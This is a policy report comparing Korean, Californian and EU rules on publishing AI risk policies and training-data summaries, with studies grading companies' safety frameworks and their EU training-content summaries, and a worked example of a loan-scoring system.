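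Both studies find the organisation of risk work poorly described. Most frameworks explain how the company decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. But the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies said nothing about internal audit. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, was the only one with a proper management committee for risk. Its framework, which SaferAI helped to write, lists the members by role, including the head of technology risk and the general counsel. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives, and noted that OpenAI's leaders can override their own safety advisers. A Korean company could settle such questions with one sentence in its notice stating who may suspend the system and who may overrule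 that person.

All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, because they rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" rather than numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes the lack of numbers, and contrasts the frameworks with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. It adds that outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks, in part because no standard audit exists.

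None of these studies grades the frameworks against the ten items of SB 53. A low score does not imply a breach, because a developer can meet the requirement to describe its approach to each item even if that approach is weak.

Naver, the one Korean company among the twelve, has a framework that scored only 10% overall, but two of its commitments are as concrete as those in the better loan-scoring entry. Naver promised to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it left final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Stelling and colleagues scored each commitment at 90%. The commitments are voluntary and concern frontier risks, so the framework is not a high-impact notice under the AI Basic Act.

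The notices themselves are harder to grade, because without a Korean register researchers must first guess which companies owe one.

### Firmer promises or vaguer ones

The main argument for publishing a policy is that it turns an internal rule into a public commitment. A company can quickly drop an internal rule without outsiders knowing. Once the rule is public, customers can hold the company to it, and an employee who wants to delay a release can cite it. In California the commitment has legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, though they consider it unclear what counts as a violation. Korean law gives the published notice a similar but weaker effect. A company must carry out its risk-management plan as well as write it, so a published promise that it ignores is evidence against it.

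The objection is that companies will respond by promising less. If the loan-scoring company posts a limit of 10% and its error rate reaches 11%, it has broken its promise, which it could have avoided by posting only "appropriate measures". A law that punishes broken promises but sets no minimum for their content therefore rewards vague promises. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' policies, argues that companies write inadequate standards and then grade themselves against them. Weak enforcement may limit the incentive to be vague. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even so, a company's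 lawyers will probably prefer vague wording because it is safer.

Some companies have made their frameworks vaguer. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's framework of February 2025 with its replacement of August 2025. The new version dropped a commitment to have outside experts test xAI's safeguards, and it changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies to a statement that xAI "may notify" them. Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025, although its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. It replaced the names of three internal councils involved in safety decisions with a reference to an "appropriate governance function". In a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, it replaced the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace with a mention of "historical rates".

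In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, looked for this pattern across the industry. Zhu collected every available version of the twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the new version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or moved the commitment.

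Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. For 30% of material changes, including new commitments, the account gave no indication of the change. For another 34%, it mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had changed. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding, and no one independent of Zhu checked it. When other models repeated part of the work, their results agreed closely on the direction of the changes but often differed on whether an announcement was clear or only partial, so the 34% figure is less reliable than the others.

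This is good evidence that frameworks grow weaker, but poor evidence that disclosure laws are the cause. Most of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind came before SB 53 took effect. Zhu compared three revisions from before 1 January 2026 with five from after it, and found that the share of changes that weakened the frameworks fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they give no sign that it made companies weaken their frameworks faster.

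Competition looks like a stronger cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some of them explicitly make their caution depend on what rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Anthropic gave up its promise in February 2026 and published a long explanation, which readers can dispute if they find it unconvincing.

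Frameworks have also grown. Zhu counted 173 new commitments across the twelve revisions, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 framework. The Future of Life Institute, too, noticed that frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached. Companies seem willing to cover more subjects, but less willing to attach numbers to them or give up the final decision.

Publishing two separate policies, as Anthropic does, may be another way to limit legal exposure, whatever the company's motive. Anthropic publishes its long-standing Responsible Scaling Policy and, since December 2025, a Frontier Compliance Framework, part of which follows SB 53 almost word for word. Stelling and colleagues graded the older policy because they judged it more comprehensive. If other companies also publish two policies, their most detailed promises may end up outside the document written for the law. Anthropic's compliance document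 does go further than SB 53 in one respect, by promising a changelog for every material update.

California requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code requires signatories to send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. Zhu thinks both rules require the wrong thing, since a company can justify a revision at length without listing what it altered. Zhu would instead require either a list of every material change and its direction or a redline, which is a copy with all edits marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which Zhu found 86 material changes.

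The four items that a Korean company must post do not include a version history. The loan-scoring company could raise its error limit from 10% to 15%, and later readers would see only the new limit. The Midas Project logs such edits at the big AI companies, but a small supplier of credit scores in Seoul is unlikely to attract the same attention. A record of the old limit would probably exist only if a bank or a rival had happened to save the page.

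## What a training-data summary must contain

Besides the risk policy, the Korean notice must cover the plan for explaining results, which the Act links to an overview of the training data. The EU and California have separate laws on training data. None of the three laws requires a company to publish the data itself, and each calls for a different kind of description.

### Data, lists, summaries and files

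A training-data summary describes what the data contain. The loan-scoring company's summary could state, for example, that its loan books cover loans to salaried workers in large cities between 2016 and 2021. A dataset list would only name the four loan books, one from each bank. The company could not publish the data themselves, two million loan records, without exposing the finances of everyone in them. Technical documentation is a file for the authorities that explains every field, correction and test. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires most makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary and keep technical documentation for the regulator.

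The detail a summary needs depends on who is reading it. A rightsholder, such as a novelist, wants to know whether a model learned from their book. "A large collection of fiction" would not tell them, but a title or website address might be enough to start a claim. A 67-year-old loan applicant wants to know whether a credit-scoring system learned from many borrowers of that age. A bank thinking of buying the system's scores wants to compare the training data with its own customers. If it lends mostly to farmers, it would need a breakdown by occupation, because scores based mostly on data from office workers may be unreliable for farmers.

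### Whether Korea requires the overview to be public

The explanation plan covers results, criteria and an overview of the training data. The decree requires providers to publish only the plan's main points, so it is unclear whether they must publish the overview.

Legal commentaries disagree on whether the rule requires providers to publish a summary of the training data. Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* says a provider must put one on its website. Baker Botts lists the main contents of the explanation plan but no separate item on data, and Chambers does the same in its account of the draft decree. Cooley writes that the provider must "provide" a summary of the data, without saying to whom. Digital Policy Alert describes the ministry's guideline on providers' duties as covering "disclosure of information on training data", which a reader could easily take to mean publication.

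The ministry's guideline supports the narrower reading. The version written shortly before the Act took effect describes the overview as information for the developer's internal management and lets the developer decide what to pass on to AI-using businesses and users. It also quotes a technical notice from the ministry that deals with the overview and the explanation plan separately. Under Article 5 of that notice, the company must define and manage an overview, but it decides which matters it needs to explain to users. The AI-using business then posts the main points it considers necessary, such as the department in charge and the procedure for requesting an explanation, or provides them in writing.

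On balance, a provider does not have to publish the overview itself. The loan-scoring company could probably comply by posting a notice that banks may write to a named department for an explanation of a score, including a description of the training data. Mondaq's article is weak evidence for the opposite view because it predates the final decree and wrongly assumes that the minister, rather than the provider, decides which systems are high-impact.

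The question is not entirely settled, because the guideline has no legal force and the Act lets the minister only recommend that companies follow the technical notice. A court might find it odd for the "main points" of a plan to omit one of the three subjects that the Act names. In one of the guideline's examples, a maker of medical AI answers a question about its training data and refers the user to the training-data information on its website, so the ministry evidently expects some companies to have such a page. According to DLA Piper, an amendment promulgated in January 2026 added a definition of "training data" to the Act, but the definition does not determine who may read a description of the data.

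The guideline also includes a suggested form for the overview, with fields for the dataset's name, file format, last update, number of items and total size, and for the purpose and method of collection. The developer also describes how it processed the dataset, summarises its contents and gives the share of items in each category. In the ministry's example of factory images, 70% of the products are sound and 30% are defective. If AI generated some of the data, the developer explains why and names the model or product.

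The Act requires the explanation only as far as is technically feasible. This limit should make little difference to a company that collected its own data, but it matters more to one that builds on an open-source model and may never have seen that model's training data. The guideline advises such a company to record what kind of source the data came from, such as public data or a third party's licence.

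A company can answer questions about its data and still disclose very little. In another of the guideline's examples, a user asks the medical AI company whether its data are skewed towards particular groups. The ministry tells the company to look up the composition of the data by race, sex and age, but the model answer includes none of these figures. In it, the company says that the system learned from several hundred thousand X-ray images and patient records from Korea and abroad, that it tries to minimise bias, and that data on some groups or diseases may be less varied. An 80-year-old patient would still not know how many people of that age were in the data.

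### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it, using an official template. This includes providers of free and open-source models. The European Commission published the template and the rules for filling it in on 24 July 2025, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

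The Commission wants the summary to help rightsholders enforce their copyright, and to help people whose personal data went into a model use their data-protection rights. It also expects researchers to use the summary to study a model's limitations, businesses that build on the model to judge how diverse its data are, and customers to learn whether a provider trains on their data. But copyright shaped the form more than anything else, as the form's longest and most precise entries show.

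The summary covers every stage of training, including the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It leaves out documents that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

**Provider, model and amount of data.** The first part identifies the provider, the model and its version, the date it reached the EU market, and any model the provider built it from. The provider then ticks a size band for each type of data, with text measured in tokens (words or parts of words).

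| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

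The bands are so wide that a model trained on 2 billion tokens would fall in the same one as a model trained on 10 trillion, which is 5,000 times as much text. Instead of choosing a band, the provider may state an approximate size for text. It also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the latest month in which it obtained data. It must mention other characteristics, such as the nationality or demographic make-up of the people in the data, only where this information is readily available, relevant and practicable to give.

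**Public datasets.** Providers must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning a free, downloadable collection that someone else compiled. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. Providers describe smaller datasets only in general terms. For a provider that trains on 5 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 150 billion tokens. The provider would not have to name a 100-billion-token collection of books, though that could hold about 750,000 novels. At most 33 datasets of one type can exceed the threshold, and a provider that used 40 of equal size would not have to name any of them.

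**Licensed and private datasets.** If a provider has paid rightsholders for a licence, it need only say so and tick the type of data. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. But a novelist whose publisher signed the contract may not know about it, and the publisher's name will not appear on the form. For private data from other sources, such as a data broker, the provider names the main datasets that are publicly known and describes the rest in general terms.

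**Crawled data.** A crawler is a program that visits websites and copies their pages. The provider must name its crawlers and give their purpose, the period of collection and the kinds of sites they visited. It must also describe how they behaved, for example whether they respected paywalls and robots.txt, a file that specifies what crawlers may copy from a site. Most providers must list the top 10% of domains, such as example.com, ranked by how much content they collected from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

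**User data.** The provider must state whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email or social media. If it used data from other services, it must describe those services in general terms. It does not have to say how many people's data it used or how long it collected the data. The entry excludes business customers' data that the provider used to adapt a model for a specific purpose.

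Companies often train a model on **synthetic data**, which is the output of another model. The provider must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used this way and link to that model's summary, if there is one. For an unreleased model, the provider must give other information, including a general description of that model's training data if this is known and rightsholders or others need it. Without that rule, a provider could train an in-house model on undisclosed books, use it to write training text for another model, and report only the new text.

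**Other sources.** Anything left over, such as scanned paper archives or examples written by paid workers, goes into a short narrative.

**Opt-outs and illegal content.** EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The provider must explain how it found and respected opt-outs and whether it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It must also describe in general terms how it kept out or removed illegal material, including images of child abuse, through measures such as keyword filters. It does not have to report how much it removed.

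The Commission's template does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. This follows the Act's preamble, which calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed.

Providers that train a model further on data that change the summary's content must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The form has a space for links to earlier versions, which the Korean notice lacks. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data it added. For a model released before August 2025, a provider may omit information that it cannot recover, or could recover only with disproportionate effort, if it explains why.

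### A crawl of 200,000 domains

A large company that trains a model on data crawled from 200,000 domains must list the top 10%, which is 20,000 domains, and may leave out the other 180,000. A start-up that crawls the same domains must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so it lists 1,000 and may leave out 199,000. The 5% rule makes a difference only for small companies that crawl fewer than 20,000 domains.

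These figures exaggerate how much text stays hidden, because the listed domains are the biggest. How much they cover depends on how unequal the domains are. As a rough model, suppose that the largest domain supplied twice as much text as the second largest, three times as much as the third, and so on down the ranking. The share of text that comes from the top *n* of *N* domains is then approximately

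(ln *n* + 0.58) / (ln *N* + 0.58),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose also that the crawl produced 2 trillion tokens in all and that a novel has about 130,000 tokens.

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Domains listed | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Domains not listed | 180,000 | 199,000 |
| Share of text from listed domains | 82% | 59% |
| Text from unlisted domains | 360 billion tokens | 830 billion tokens |
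| Text from the largest unlisted domain | 8 million tokens (about 60 novels) | 156 million tokens (about 1,200 novels) |

If every domain had supplied the same amount of text, the lists would cover only 10% and 0.5% of it. In real crawls, some domains supply far more text than others, so the true coverage is probably closer to the table's figures. But the start-up could still leave out a site with more text than many publishers have ever put online.

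A small press whose website ranks 60,000th would appear on neither list, even though, under the same assumptions, each company would have taken about 2.6 million tokens from it, the length of about 20 novels. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

The owner of a listed site learns little beyond the fact that the crawler copied from it. The list need not show how much text each domain supplied or which pages were copied. It also gives only the main domain, such as example.com, so a writer whose blog is on a large hosting service would see the service's name but still not know whether the model was trained on the blog.

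Neither company would have to list any domains if it had obtained the same pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. The template treats a copy of this archive as a public dataset, so the company would only have to give its name and a link. Rightsholders can look up their own sites in Common Crawl's public index, but companies usually filter the archive before training, and the template requires them to describe only their general approach to choosing which parts to use. The small press could therefore find its pages in the archive without learning whether they were kept for training.

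### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013, now section 3111 of the state's Civil Code, covers generative AI systems that the public in California can use, if the developer released or substantially modified them in 2022 or later. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets on its website. xAI has challenged the law in court. The summary must include

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
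2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which general ranges are enough;
4. the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels;
5. whether the datasets contain material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
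8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that cannot identify individuals;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed them, and why;
10. the period in which the data were collected, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

This list is broader than the EU template in places. It includes a direct question about personal information, which appears in the EU template only as one example of how to describe certain datasets. It requires the collection period for all data, while the EU template requires it only for crawled data and some public datasets. It also covers the purpose of the data and the types of labels, which have no separate entries in the EU template.

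California's requirement is also much easier to answer vaguely, because it has no form or threshold above which a developer must name a dataset, and it doesn't require a list of domains. The large company with 200,000 domains might be able to describe its sources only as "publicly available websites". It could then answer yes to the questions about copyright, personal information and synthetic data, and the answers would be the same for almost every large chatbot model. A rightsholder would learn that the data contain copyrighted works, but not whose. The EU form is more useful to rightsholders because providers must name sources above its thresholds, even if most of the smaller sites are missing.

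Both laws can apply to the same company. A developer that offers its chatbot in Paris and Los Angeles could reuse much of its EU summary in California, but it would have to add the purpose of the datasets and the dates they were first used. A document written for California's AB 2013 would lack the domain list and the account of opt-outs that the EU requires.

### The loan scorer

Neither foreign law covers the loan-scoring company, but filling in the EU template for it shows what such a form leaves out. Under type of data, the company would tick "other" and write "two million loan records". It would tick "no" for public datasets, crawled data, user data and synthetic data. It would describe the four banks' loan books as private datasets that contain personal data in Korean. Unless it judged the borrowers' demographic make-up readily available and relevant, it could answer every required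 question truthfully without saying anything about them.

The next table compares the entries closest to what an applicant or a bank would want to know. The Korean column shows the ministry's suggested form, which the company may keep private.

| What the reader needs | EU template | AB 2013 | Korean form |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the banks made the loans | Latest date on which the company obtained data | Period of collection | Date of the last update |
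| Who the borrowers were | Demographic features, if available and relevant | Whether the data include personal information | A short summary of the data |
| Which groups are missing | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| What counted as failing to repay | No entry | Types of labels | Share of records in each category |

The dates matter because lending conditions change. If the company bought the loan books in March 2025, it would enter March 2025 in the EU form, even if the banks had made all the loans before 2022, when Korean interest rates were much lower. A household that could repay at those rates might not be able to now.

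Missing groups are harder to spot than old data. The loan records don't include anyone all four banks refused, and may include very few people who had recently moved to Korea. The system still scores such people by treating them like the borrowers they most resemble in income, occupation and debts.

The label is the outcome that the system learns to predict, and the banks may define it differently. Suppose one bank records a default when a payment is 30 days late and another waits 90 days. A shopkeeper who pays 40 days late every winter but always catches up is recorded as a defaulter only by the first bank. If that bank has most of the self-employed customers, the system will overestimate the risk of lending to self-employed people. A provider could correctly answer California's question about labels with "repaid or defaulted" without revealing this problem.

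A useful entry need not be long. The company could write this:

> The system learned from two million loans that four banks made between January 2016 and December 2021. We followed each loan for two years. Borrowers over 60 account for 6% of the loans and self-employed borrowers for 9%. The data contain no refused applications and very few loans to foreign residents. We count a loan as defaulted if any payment was 90 days late, even if the borrower later repaid everything.

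From this summary, the 67-year-old applicant would learn that the system was trained on about 120,000 loans to people over 60, but not how accurately it scores people in that age group. A bank where a quarter of the customers are over 60 would know to test the scores on its own past loans before relying on them. Someone who fell three months behind during an illness and then repaid in full would learn that the system counts loans like theirs as failures, and could raise this with the bank.

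The EU covers systems like this one under its separate rules on high-risk AI. According to the ministry's guideline, which compares Korean and European duties, Article 10 of the EU Act sets quality standards for training data, and Article 13 requires the provider to supply specifications of the data with the system. The bank receives these specifications and can use them to decide whether the scores suit its customers. The Act does not require the bank to show the specifications to the people it refuses.

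## What providers have published about training data

The EU duty to publish a training-data summary for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began in August 2025. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded every summary they could find by mid-January 2026. They found four, plus a Microsoft document that looked like one. By early December, their public tracker listed 80.

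### How the study searched and scored

The EU has no central list of summaries. A provider must publish its summary alongside the model but can choose which page to put it on. Blankvoort and colleagues searched the web for phrases such as "public summary of training content", tried AI search tools, and read model repositories, technical reports and companies' legal pages. They first looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They then used an index of open-source AI to look for smaller developers.

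To grade what it found, the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin that runs the tracker, split the official template into 242 questions. One evaluator marks each answer 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0, and a second evaluator checks the marks. Each question has a weight from 1 to 25. The lab lists these weights in its *Methodology* and acknowledges that choosing them is subjective.

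Every summary gets two scores. Transparency measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness measures only whether readers can easily access and understand the information. Nobody tested whether a novelist or a business could do anything with a summary. The evaluators assumed that companies' answers were true unless something in the document contradicted them, so a company that invented its list of datasets could get an A.

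On the website's account, each score is

100 × (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights),

counting only the questions that apply. A company that used no crawler, for instance, loses nothing by leaving out the details of its crawling. The paper describes a series of averages instead, but the totals it reports fit the website's formula better. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, and the other grades start at 90% (A), 80% (B+), 75% (B), 60% (C+), 50% (C), 40% (D+) and 25% (D). Anything lower is an F.

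The list of crawled domains has the highest weight, with four questions worth 25 points each. Two count towards transparency, for which the crawling section offers 463 points, and two towards usefulness, for which it offers only 103. A company that leaves out the list but answers everything else perfectly would score 89% for transparency in that section and 51% for usefulness. This probably explains much of the gap between the transparency and usefulness grades that large developers later received.

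### The first five documents

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Problems the graders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant text |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No contact details for the company itself, no version number |
| SmolLM3-3B, Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | An entry on synthetic data in the wrong place, a web page that is hard to save |
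| Bielik v3 11B Instruct, SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Datasets described in other documents |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections, including the one on user data |

Blankvoort and colleagues concluded that a good summary is feasible because three small organisations had written one. They asked the four developers with labelled summaries to discuss the results, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time of writing. It accepted the criticisms and promised to take them into account next time.

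The template was easier for those three developers to complete, though. Bria AI trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The usefulness questions on crawling did not apply to SmolLM3 or Apertus. Bielik's developers had to answer them and scored 51.46% in that part, which is the score a summary gets if it loses all the points for the domain list and no others.

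Microsoft received a low grade for a document that it called a "data summary card" and did not present as the summary required by the Act. It had released Phi-4 in December 2024, so it had until August 2027 to publish the required summary. The graders included the card because a reader who found it beside the model would reasonably take it for the official summary. The card gave readers little information, and Microsoft answered one question about training data by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

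### From five summaries to eighty

The leading developers waited until enforcement was close to publish their summaries. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on the website Tech Policy Press, reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the European AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule. By 7 August the tracker listed 39 summaries, only one of them from a Chinese company, MiniMax. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have since published theirs.

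In early December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, showed grades for 64 of the 80 summaries. Eleven had a B+ or better for usefulness, 26 had a C or C+, and 27 had a D+ or worse. Transparency grades were higher, with only three summaries below a C. The table gives the results for eight developers.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
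| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Adobe | 1 | C+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C, once C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each get almost the same grades across their own models, which suggests they reuse their wording. Microsoft's eight graded summaries vary much more, from C+ to D for transparency and from C to F for usefulness. The Swiss team's second summary, for Apertus v1.5, got a lower transparency grade than its first, despite the promise to improve.

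### Apertus and GPT-6 Astra side by side

Apertus received grades of A and A+, while GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+. The Apertus summary earned full marks for public datasets, which a summary can get only by naming each large dataset, linking to it and giving its version. The graders treated the detailed questions on private, crawled, user and synthetic data as not applicable, apparently because the developers had answered no for each type. The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

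| What a reader might ask | Apertus | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which large public datasets did the developer use? | Named, with links and versions | Common Crawl, with no link or version |
| Which websites did it crawl? | Apparently none | Types of site, with no names |
| Did it use licensed or other private data? | Apparently not | "Other" for licences; yes for other private data, with no sources named |
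| Did it use people's conversations? | Apparently not | Yes, from ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Did it use synthetic data? | Apparently not | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |

A small publisher could follow the Apertus links and search the datasets for its own pages. OpenAI discloses that Common Crawl was one source, but not which edition it used. Common Crawl releases a new edition every few weeks, so the publisher could find its site in one edition without knowing whether OpenAI had used that edition.

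OpenAI's answer about its own crawling is even less helpful. The template requires the names of the most heavily crawled domains, but OpenAI wrote only that they include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", along with government resources, document-sharing services and community sites, which describes a large part of the web. OpenAI also says the crawling ran from roughly March 2013 to May 2026. The company was founded in 2015, so someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, but the only crawler it names is its own, GPTBot.

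The summary has some practical value because it puts two useful facts in one place. Website owners can learn that blocking GPTBot should keep new pages out of OpenAI's own crawl. ChatGPT users can learn that their conversations may become training data, and find a link to the settings. Neither fact is new, since OpenAI links to existing pages on both subjects.

Readers outside publishing may care more about which languages the data cover. Bielik's developers state that their data cover Polish and EU law and administration and include the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia. A Polish council choosing a model could use that information. OpenAI describes its data as multilingual, with "strong English coverage" and substantial amounts of the EU's official languages. The council could not tell from this description how much Polish text the model was trained on.

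OpenAI is not unusual in any of this. The AI Accountability Lab's post *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Mistral had not named its crawler either, so website owners cannot block it by name. Anthropic wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain day, and Google described whole families of models in one document even where their training differed. xAI's section on illegal content did not mention removing images of child abuse.

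### Why the grades differ

Small open projects may have less to hide. A developer that trains only on public datasets reveals little by naming them, and nothing if it has already released them. A company that crawls the web itself would show rivals where it finds good text and show publishers whom they could sue. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the disclosures may create legal exposure for providers. This explanation fits most of the table, and Adobe's B+ for usefulness does not refute it, because a large company can also have data that are easy to describe. But openness alone doesn't produce a good summary. DeepSeek-V4 and Phi-4 have downloadable weights but some of the lowest grades on the list.

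The template also permits vague answers. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, published in December 2025 by the European think tank Open Future, criticises it for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures. OpenAI therefore complied when it ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens". Much of what it wrote about private data also complies, because the template requires names only for datasets that are publicly known. But the template is specific about the domain list, and the companies have not done what it requires.

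In *EU AI Act training transparency*, a post on a personal blog, Maynard argues that a list of who has published mostly shows who released a new model recently, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. This was a good explanation of the early gaps, but it is weaker now that every leading American developer has published at least one summary. It also doesn't address the quality of the summaries.

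The grades partly reflect the graders' own priorities. The graders count optional entries as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that volunteer more. A company can gain 20 points for listing more domains than the law requires and another 20 for giving the sources of individual works, which the template does not require. A fully compliant summary could therefore score below 100%. The weights also favour rightsholders. The domain list is worth 100 points and a description of the people represented in the data as a whole is worth 6, though the description would matter more to the 67-year-old who was refused a loan.

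The D+ grades are still fair on the central point, because the law requires the missing domain names. But a C+ does not show that a company broke the law, and an A+ does not show that its data are good.

### Models with no summary

The tracker also lists 46 models that need a summary, according to the graders' "preliminary analysis", but for which they could find none. Google has 14, Anthropic six, OpenAI four and Bria AI, despite its high grades, one. The list had 20 models in August and has grown faster than the number of summaries, although companies have also released many models since then.

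Some of these models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, may not legally need a summary of their own. The related GPT-5.6 Luna has a summary, which might also cover Sol if OpenAI built Sol from Luna without substantially changing it. The graders acknowledge this but intend to treat such models as separate, because both are powerful enough to pose systemic risks. OpenAI takes a broad view of what one summary can cover, stating that its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

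Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that companies might present new models as updates to old ones to keep the later deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released GPT-OSS on 5 August 2025, three days too late for the extension, and both are on the list of models without summaries. Microsoft has published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, although these models date from 2023 and did not need one before August 2027.

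A missing entry can also mean that the graders didn't find the document. They describe summaries as very hard to find and say they came across some by accident. OpenAI linked its summaries from a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. A novelist with only an afternoon to search would probably find fewer summaries than a research team.

### What the AI Office has done

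According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working out what the rules required. Mistral did not reply. The AI Office could not yet enforce the duty then.

The AI Office's powers began on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the office's approach before then as very cooperative, but did not find the letters simple, despite their title, "Simple request for information".

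Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received letters requiring them to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the letters went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one. The answers go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders will see a result only if companies publish new or better summaries.

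A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine. The AI Office can also order a company to take specific measures, but it does not seem to have gone that far over a summary. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these concerned safety incidents. The same newsletter describes an open letter from campaigners and researchers who want the Commission to use its full range of powers to follow up on its August requests.

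The number of published summaries has grown from 39 to 80 since early August, which suggests that the prospect of enforcement got companies to publish. It has had less effect on what the summaries contain. For example, OpenAI dated its GPT-6 Astra summary 2 September, nine days after the first letters went out, but still named no domains.

### The Californian statements

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a separate statement. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), academics who campaigned for data disclosures as "nutrition facts" for AI influenced both the Californian and European rules.

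OpenAI could not meet the Californian requirements by reposting its summary for GPT-6 Astra. The summary would cover several of the twelve items, including the types of data, their approximate quantity, the use of synthetic data and the filtering. But California also requires answers on four points that the summary does not settle. OpenAI does not state outright whether the data contain copyrighted works, gives no yes or no on licences, and does not say when it first used any dataset. It also says only that it filters the data to reduce the amount of personal information.

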